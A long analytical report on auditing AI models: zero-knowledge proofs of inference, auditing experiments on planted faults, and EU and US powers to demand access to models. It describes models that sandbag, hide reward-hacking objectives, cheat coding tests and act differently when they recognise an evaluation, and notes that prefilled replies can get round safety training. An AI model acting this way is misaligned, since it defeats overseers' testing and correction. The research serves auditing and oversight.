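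The regions can become extremely small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that draws a straight boundary is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that fraction is less than one in a billion. Explanations may be easier to check on real data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some methods give checkable explanations for ordinary tables with few columns.

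Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem assumes that the checkers receive a random sample of cases. It doesn't apply to an auditor who can choose her own inputs, because she can put all of them inside the region the explanation covers. She still has to know which inputs are realistic, though. They conclude that the only way forward is to give auditors more access to the model. They also warn that an explanation can pass this test and still mislead.

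### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Le Merrer and Trédan hoped that cryptography would eventually let companies prove their explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does part of this using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret data.

1. **The bank commits to its weights.** Before anyone applies, it publishes a short string computed from them. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. The model's general design is public.

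2. **The bank and the applicant agree on random numbers.** The explanation method needs them, and a bank that picked its own could keep trying until it got an explanation it liked. The bank therefore commits to one random value in advance, the applicant sends another with her application, and the system uses their sum. Neither side can control the result.

3. **The bank runs LIME.** In the main tests, this method created 300 slightly altered copies of an application and ran the model on each. It then fitted a simple weighted sum to the model's answers, and reported the five inputs with the largest weights.

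4. **The bank produces the proof.** The proof shows that the altered copies came from the agreed random numbers, that the committed model produced the answers, and that the weighted sum fits them almost as well as possible. It doesn't repeat the fitting, because checking that a solution is close to the best one takes less work than finding it. The applicant's computer then checks the proof.

With standard LIME, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors to produce a proof. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes, and the applicant needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it. A more elaborate version, which first looks for a nearby application with the opposite result, took nearly five minutes.

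Yadav and colleagues used tiny models. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, and their other models were sets of five or six decision trees.

### What the proof leaves open

*ExpProof* would stop the bank's trick with the 60-point rule, because the proof shows that the committed model, not the 60-point rule, produced both the decision and the answers that LIME used. This works only if every applicant checks against the same published commitment. If the bank gave each applicant a different commitment, it could still use a different model for each.

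The proof doesn't establish that LIME's explanation is faithful, because LIME approximates the model with a weighted sum, which may fit badly even when it is calculated correctly.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. For example, LIME's altered copies may not look like real applications, so a model could use the address only when an application looks realistic. LIME would then correctly show that the address made little difference to the copies, and the proof would be valid, but the bank would still be refusing people because of where they live.

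A proof of how the developer trained the model might help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. But these times are for a challenge of only 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while developers train frontier models on trillions. Someone would also have to judge whether the training was innocent, because a proof cannot establish that.

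### Proofs for large language models

At the end of 2025, zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for commercial language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for a single run of the 13-billion-weight version. At zkLLM's rate, with one run per token, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

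Some researchers save time by checking only part of a model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers only a sample of the model's layers, and its tests include one run on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals a small selection of activations and weights for the customer to check. The method prepares its proofs in milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same kind of model. Full proofs on ordinary processors remain slow even for old models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof covering 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 526 seconds for a larger version.

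Much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves whole replies but doesn't keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to hide the model's weights, its reasoning and the developer's private instructions, but part of the zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

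| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) | 450 seconds | Partly proved |

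The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. That might be enough for an answer of "accept" or "refuse", but not for a long one. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks every token and the sampling, but after about 20,000 proofs it would leak a secret model's weights.

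Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. A developer therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version, or the proof will be about a model they aren't using.

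Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving with FlashProve still takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The initial commitment takes 39 minutes but covers roughly 16 million requests. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the code all match, so someone still has to audit them.

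A regulator could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a random sample of responses, chosen after the developer has sent them. Proving one response in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9 per cent to the cost of running the model. If the developer had secretly used another model for one response in 1,000, about 3,000 proofs would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution, by the same formula as before.

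Proofs could also support the kind of explanation a developer can truthfully supply. An auditor might choose 300 loan applications, change only the address in each, and require proof that the committed model gave the reported answers. At FlashProve's speed, 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 45 minutes on one GPU. The auditor would then know how often changing the address changed the answer on those applications, without holding the model or trusting the developer's report. She still wouldn't know why, or whether the model had recognised the test. Secure hardware can provide similar assurance with less computation, but she would have to trust the company that made the chip.

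## How much does access to a model's internals help an auditor?

Access to a model's internals helps auditors answer some questions, but in experiments the help has been less reliable than one might expect. Auditors have often learned more by searching the training data, training the model a little further, or controlling how they prompt it. Internals matter most when a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test, since auditors can't rule that out from its answers alone.

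### Is black-box access enough?

No number of queries can prove a failure absent, and Casper and colleagues give more practical reasons for going beyond black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so her results depend on her guesses about which ones matter. For example, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A developer that knows what the tests look like can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

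A black-box auditor can't test a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. This matters because a thief who copied the model could leave the filter behind. With white-box access, she could test the model alone. She could also use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, which is more efficient than guessing.

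*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that its most important advantage is producing evidence that clearly concerns the system itself. A skewed dataset may or may not affect what a model does, but if the model gives a discriminatory answer, nobody can dispute that the system produced it. Black-box tests are also cheap enough to repeat often, and auditors can reuse them when a developer changes the model's design. They can cover hypothetical cases before release, and they don't require a company to reveal its code or data.

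Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide what someone needs to seek a legal remedy. Auditors will therefore often need other information too, such as output probabilities, though Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that deeper access will become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis.

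Despite their differences, both papers support giving auditors more than black-box access in some cases. To decide which cases, Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption has the burden of proof, much as in court.

The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on what the law presumes. One clear example refutes a presumption that a model never does a certain thing. But if the law presumes that the model does it at least once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 tests in which the model doesn't do it to reject that presumption, by the formula in the last section. On this approach, an auditor should get more access when no practical number of queries could settle the question.

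This is a sensible way to decide, but it assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A bad answer in a test is strong evidence however the model came to give it, but good answers, even 3,000 of them, are much weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Casper and colleagues mostly describe what auditors could do with more access and don't measure how much more they would find. Later experiments have tried to measure this, usually by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it.

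### Finding a hidden objective

In an experiment published in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective without knowing in advance what it was.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that auditors with access to both the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed. The game therefore can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. It also included only one team with this kind of black-box access.

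Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* repeated the game with AI agents in place of people. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They found that both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. These figures may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them.

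Black-box methods did badly on a later copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The copy recommended films nobody had asked about and wrote numbers with needless decimal places, because it had learned that reward models score such things highly. After further training to hide its objective, its answers almost never disclosed that objective under automated questioning, even when the questioner had been given it in advance.

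The researchers also tried two less direct methods. One made the model write the user's next message, and the other made it continue a description of an AI assistant's strange behaviour. On the original model, the first had revealed relevant information in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent, but both essentially failed on the copy.

A sparse autoencoder was more promising. It found a feature that activated where the copy was exploiting one of the reward models' errors. But the feature also activated on chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They don't know whether the autoencoder would have helped a team that didn't.

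### Detecting a model that hides its abilities

A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters to regulators because a developer may test whether a model can do dangerous things to decide how many safeguards it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

One team prepared five models, and auditors had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one kind of test unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

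In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified only one model correctly, wrongly suspected all three harmless ones, and said Cedar was the only model they would confidently deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked genuine.

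The auditors had the weights throughout, so limited access alone doesn't explain the failure. They relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, but they also had probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in the model's activations. Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough, partly because harmless habits also set them off.

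In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples from each test. Training Cedar on a single example raised its scores sharply, which exposed its sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one harmless model, but they became less suspicious of Oak, which they had classified correctly before. They finished with two right answers out of five. Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on one. Analysis after the game suggests that this training would probably have exposed it.

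| What auditors did | What it revealed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts and tried other prompts | Suspicious underperformance by Oak on hacking exercises | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Looked for deception in activations | Signs of deception in one sandbagging model | False alarms from harmless habits |
| Trained the model on a correct example of the same task | The full ability of both sandbagging models | Some harmless models improved too |
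| Trained the model on other tasks, or trained it not to refuse | Little of use | Didn't reliably remove the sandbagging |

The most useful access here was permission to train the model on the task in question. This worked better for removing sandbagging than for proving it had occurred, because a model that isn't sandbagging can also improve with training. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon may only need to know how well it can perform. The regulator can have an auditor train it on a few examples and measure the result, without deciding whether it was sandbagging.

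The evidence is thin, since it comes from one team of auditors and a handful of models. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal. On the other hand, these password-locked models didn't have to work out when to underperform, and a model that did might reveal this in its chain of thought.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools. It used versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had each been given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, were obvious. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain situations.

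The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then taught the models to conceal the behaviour, because many would otherwise admit to it. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9 per cent, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. To teach concealment, the researchers showed all the models evasive answers to copy. For half of them, they also penalised confessions, which made those models harder to catch. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

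An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool or set of tools. The agent ran 16 times on every model in each configuration.

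| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The model writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The model must continue a reply that the auditor has started | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
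| Petri | Supplies 50 conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the model into likely next words. On models with the weaker concealment training, their average success rate was higher than ordinary chat's if the model had learned its behaviour from documents (46.9 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent), and about the same if it had been trained on conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, their average was between three and four percentage points lower than chat's.

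Extra tools could make the agent a worse auditor by distracting it, even though it could ignore them. Honesty steering, for instance, often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the researchers think this problem may shrink as agents improve.

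Still, the tools sometimes made a large difference. On a version of the model that had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents, the agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with batches of text completions or prefilled replies.

However, AuditBench tested only limited white-box access. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens returned readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't examine the model's internals during a suspicious conversation of its own choosing. It also couldn't use gradients or train the model, which had helped most in the sandbagging game, and it had no training data to search. The results are a good reason not to assume that access to internals always helps, but they don't measure the most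 an expert could do with it.

### The best black-box tools need unusual access

In principle, text completion, user sampling and prefilling require only black-box access, because the auditor sends text and reads what comes back. But they need more control than the ordinary chat in AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as similar to what most developers' interfaces provide. Text completion requires removing the usual chat format, user sampling requires making the model write the user's part of the conversation, and prefilling requires writing the beginning of the model's reply. A company that gives an auditor its customers' interface may therefore withhold the three most successful tools while truthfully saying that the auditor has black-box access.

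This kind of control can expose faults that ordinary questions miss. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an agent that didn't mention Anthropic would see nothing unusual. When the agent made the model write users' messages, many of these invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, because the model's training data included such users. This led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

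It's less clear how much of the overall improvement came from control over the format. The same methods did no better than ordinary chat when they took one prompt at a time, partly because the agent often didn't use them. The successful versions had another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. The researchers didn't test the same batches in the ordinary chat format, so some of the benefit may have come from asking more varied questions. Petri was the closest comparison, but its scenarios were mostly about sabotage and didn't suit many of the planted behaviours.

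A developer could offer this control through a special interface without exposing any weights or activations. People can also use prefilled replies to get around a model's safety training, which is a reason to limit the interface to approved auditors. Those auditors would still have much less than white-box access.

### When more queries can replace deeper access

Two years after Cen's paper with Alur, Goyal, Cen and colleagues measured how far auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model the auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large the auditing networks were, to find out which combinations would give equally good results.

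When measuring discrimination, the number of queries and amount of computing power mattered more than access. The researchers trained 1,650 simple classifiers and measured how much each one's average prediction differed between two groups. That difference depends on the outputs, so it makes sense that seeing more outputs was the best way to measure it.

Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect manipulation, where a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor did best when she could see activations from the model's early layers, probably because these still contain a lot of information about the input. She would also need assurance that the activations were genuine, since a developer willing to fake an answer might fake those too.

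The researchers also tested whether auditors could detect lies by four language models with roughly 24 to 72 billion weights. Seeing one layer of activations helped a great deal, but seeing more added little. More access didn't always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the auditors' training examples. This suggests that a regulator could sometimes get most of the benefit by granting access to a small part of a model. But other methods might make better use of the extra layers. The first two experiments also involved classifiers far simpler than any frontier model.

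### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, is the best argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In the reverse experiment, adding such reasoning reduced the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

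These results are persuasive because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change in both directions. An auditor who had only seen o3's behaviour when it noticed the test would have thought it considerably safer than it was. The experiment required the full chain of thought and the ability to edit it and let the model continue, but not access to activations. Like prefilling, such editing controls the text the model works from, but ordinary interfaces don't allow it.

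An auditor needs access to a model's internals to detect when the model recognises a test without writing this down. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into prose. On these figures, an auditor who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the cases.

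The 6.5 per cent figure is less certain than the figures for o3, because a signal in the activations may again show only that the prompt looked artificial. It also doesn't establish that the model behaved differently as a result.

Steering can help an auditor test how a model behaves when its evaluation awareness is reduced. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. An auditor can't easily do the same with a prompt, because telling a model "this is not a test" may not reduce its evaluation awareness. Steering can also produce misleading results, as the false confessions in AuditBench show, so an auditor should check that an unrelated change of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

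Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This is a reasonable precaution when an auditor is looking for deception or attempts to escape human control, Apollo's main concern, but it is too strong as a general rule. If a lender's model refuses more applicants when only their address changes, the auditor has found a problem, whether or not the model recognised the test. Apollo tests frontier models for their developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, though this doesn't weaken its evidence.

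### Planted and natural faults

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the faults themselves so that they would know the right answer. Real faults may be easier or harder to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

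The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. Batches of text completions revealed the hidden behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on 40,000 documents about that behaviour. This isn't surprising given the training, but a frontier model's training data are unlikely to describe an undiscovered fault so fully. Planting a fault may also leave unusually clear traces in activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

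Researchers sometimes plant behaviours in models by accident. Because of a mistake in AuditBench's training data, some models learned to add an invented user reply after their own answers. These replies appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers examined, and they had to correct the data, retrain the models and repeat the experiments.

The best evidence on natural faults, meaning those nobody planted, is discouraging for interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools on natural behaviours. They didn't improve predictions, although each had helped in earlier games with planted faults. Most of the natural behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. The researchers suggest that more sophisticated behaviours might have clearer internal signs, but they admit that failing on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

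Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find, because researchers often train models to hide them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three of these models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Mythos 5's biased reasoning wasn't well hidden either. Much of it was readable in the transcript, but before it did harm, nobody had created the situation that brought it out.

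For faults like that, testing the model in many situations may be more useful than looking inside it. Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours and helped to find others in the Claude 4 models that had not been planted. But a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

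### Choosing access to suit the question

These results suggest that an auditor should first decide what she wants to know. The table gives the least access that seems likely to produce a useful answer.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does changing an applicant's address change the decision? | Ordinary black-box access, with enough queries |
| Does the model have a fault that nobody has described? | Black-box access with control over the prompt format and the start of replies |
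| Can the model do more than it shows in tests? | Permission to train it on the task |
| Does it behave well because it has written that it is in a test? | The full chain of thought and the ability to edit it |
| Does it recognise tests without writing this down? | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| How did the fault arise? | Training data and records |

Only the question about unspoken awareness strictly requires reading activations. Training the model also counts as white-box access, but the auditor can send examples to the developer's servers and test the result without seeing any weights or activations. The developer would have to allow training that it might not offer to customers and keep the auditor's version separate from the model in use.

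Training records are harder to replace. An auditor can change a prompt to find out what triggers a behaviour, and activations may suggest what is happening inside the model, but neither can establish that a developer removed a useful set of training tasks, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. An auditor with only the weights could study the model for months without discovering the removal.

Access also affects how much an auditor can conclude from finding no problems. An auditor who finds no hidden abilities using only ordinary chat has learned much less than one who trained the model on the relevant task and still found none. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Karvonen and colleagues add that developers who cite interpretability tools should separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.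 Otherwise, a reading of the activations may look like independent confirmation when it only repeats what the model wrote.

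## What can governments require developers to hand over?

The European Commission can require a developer to give Commission officials, or experts the Commission appoints, almost complete access to its model, including the weights. US authorities can mostly require documents and testimony. Outside researchers have no general legal right in either place to examine a frontier model. Few of the rules require developers to explain why a model behaved as it did.

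The table covers government powers and two voluntary schemes, but not individuals' rights under the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act.

| Regime | Who benefits | Explanation, document or access? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Documents |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and other information, possibly including explanations |
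| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Access |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators chosen by the developer | Access, with exemptions |
| EU Digital Services Act (large platforms) | Regulators, and researchers they approve | All three for regulators, data for researchers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The public and state agencies | Documents |
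| US Federal Trade Commission investigations | The agency | Documents, and explanations through written answers and testimony |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditors hired by six companies | An audit, with no set level of access |

### The AI Act's three steps

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

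Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, the training methods, where the data came from and the computing power used. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe how it tested the model, what it found, and how it adjusted the model's behaviour.

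Annex XI requires developers to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". This could be almost as useful as an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, which the annex doesn't require. Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 was arguably a key design choice, and from a good record of it an official could have learned which training tasks the company had dropped and why. But a developer could object that one set of tasks is too small a detail to be "key", and before the incident most people would probably have agreed.

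Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It can also fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

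The Commission could use Article 91 to ask why a model did something, but it would have to word the question carefully. No developer can completely explain a frontier model's behaviour, so a demand for a complete explanation would expose the company to a fine for an incomplete answer whatever it wrote. Asking for every internal analysis of an incident and the test results behind it would be fairer and more useful, because the company can hand those over.

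As a last step, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this in two situations, after the Office consults a board of national representatives. The Office can check whether a developer is complying if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, without first finding that information insufficient.

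### How far the Commission can look inside

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording left unclear how much access a developer had to give. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, removes most of the doubt by stating that access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...".

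The regulation names several kinds of access. The right-hand column shows what each would seem to allow an auditor to do.

| Access the Commission may request | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | Change only an applicant's address and compare the answers |
| Model weights | Train the model on a few examples of a dangerous task to see how well it can do it |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state while it runs | Read activations, or suppress signs that the model recognises a test |
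| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Check which filters surround the model that customers use |
| Internal access, up to employee level and beyond | Use the developer's own research tools and less restricted versions of the model |

Access under Article 92 covers nearly everything that helped auditors in the experiments in the last section. The main gap is the model's training history, because Article 92 concerns access to the model and not to a company's files. The Commission would have to request those files under Article 91.

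The Commission can have access to a model's weights without receiving a copy. It must specify the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, so it could choose to work on the developer's servers. The regulation doesn't rule out a copy, but it requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If officials can run the same tests remotely, a developer could argue that a copy is more than the evaluation needs.

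The Commission can also set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of this access. These standards matter because an auditor may need thousands of runs to compare two refusal rates, which is impractical through an interface that allows only 50 a day. More generally, developers must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and prepare the model for them. But logs also help a company notice theft, and an attacker who stole an evaluator's credentials would be harder to detect if nobody was recording their use. The Commission would therefore need some other way to watch its own evaluators.

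If there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission may order urgent interim measures against a developer, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight. In a dispute over a model's behaviour, the Commission could therefore act before anyone had explained the behaviour.

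These powers are meant for checking compliance and investigating large-scale risks, so someone refused a bank loan can't use them to find out why. The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered might not learn much either, because the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets it obtains in proceedings.

Staffing may limit regulators more than the law does, since they can make little use of a right to inspect activations without people who know what to look for. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit enforcing these rules had 36 people. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

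### Experts the Commission appoints

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources that might compromise the expert's independence from developers. It must also consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify an expert who has had such a contract, which is probably sensible. Much of the experience in testing frontier models belongs to organisations such as Apollo Research that have worked for the models' developers, and a ban would exclude many of the people best able to do the job.

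Experts must protect confidential information and maintain proper security. The developer may object to an expert who doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about an expert's independence or if their security lapses.

These provisions don't give academics access to frontier models for their own research. An academic can't apply for access under Article 92, and if the Commission appoints her, she works on its behalf and under its secrecy rules. The scientific panel has a little more influence because it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Companies that build products on a model can demand documentation about its abilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

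### The Code of Practice

Outside evaluators have better prospects under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk and commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they release a model.

Under Appendix 3.4, the people testing the model should have "adequate access to the model", which can extend, "as appropriate", to its activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits (the raw scores it turns into probabilities for its next word). They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The appendix suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

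Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must use in addition to their own staff. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. These terms are good, and on paper they would permit most of the white-box methods in the last section. But the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave the developer a lot of discretion, and the developer chooses the evaluators.

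One of the two exemptions from external evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with acceptable risks. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests of ability, and the developer must not know of any difference likely to increase the risk materially. A new frontier model will usually be too capable to qualify. The exemption is more worrying for faults in a model's behaviour, because a fault the developer hasn't discovered doesn't disqualify the model. Before the summer's incidents, for example, a successor to Mythos 5 with lower scores and even worse judgement might have qualified.

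The other exemption applies if signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then only has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some such exemption is necessary while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also qualify because its own terms were so demanding that no evaluator would accept them.

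Industry groups objected to outside evaluation while the Code was being drafted. In March 2025, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained that external risk assessments were burdensome and that trade secrets were under threat. Meta refused to sign the final version that July, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe.

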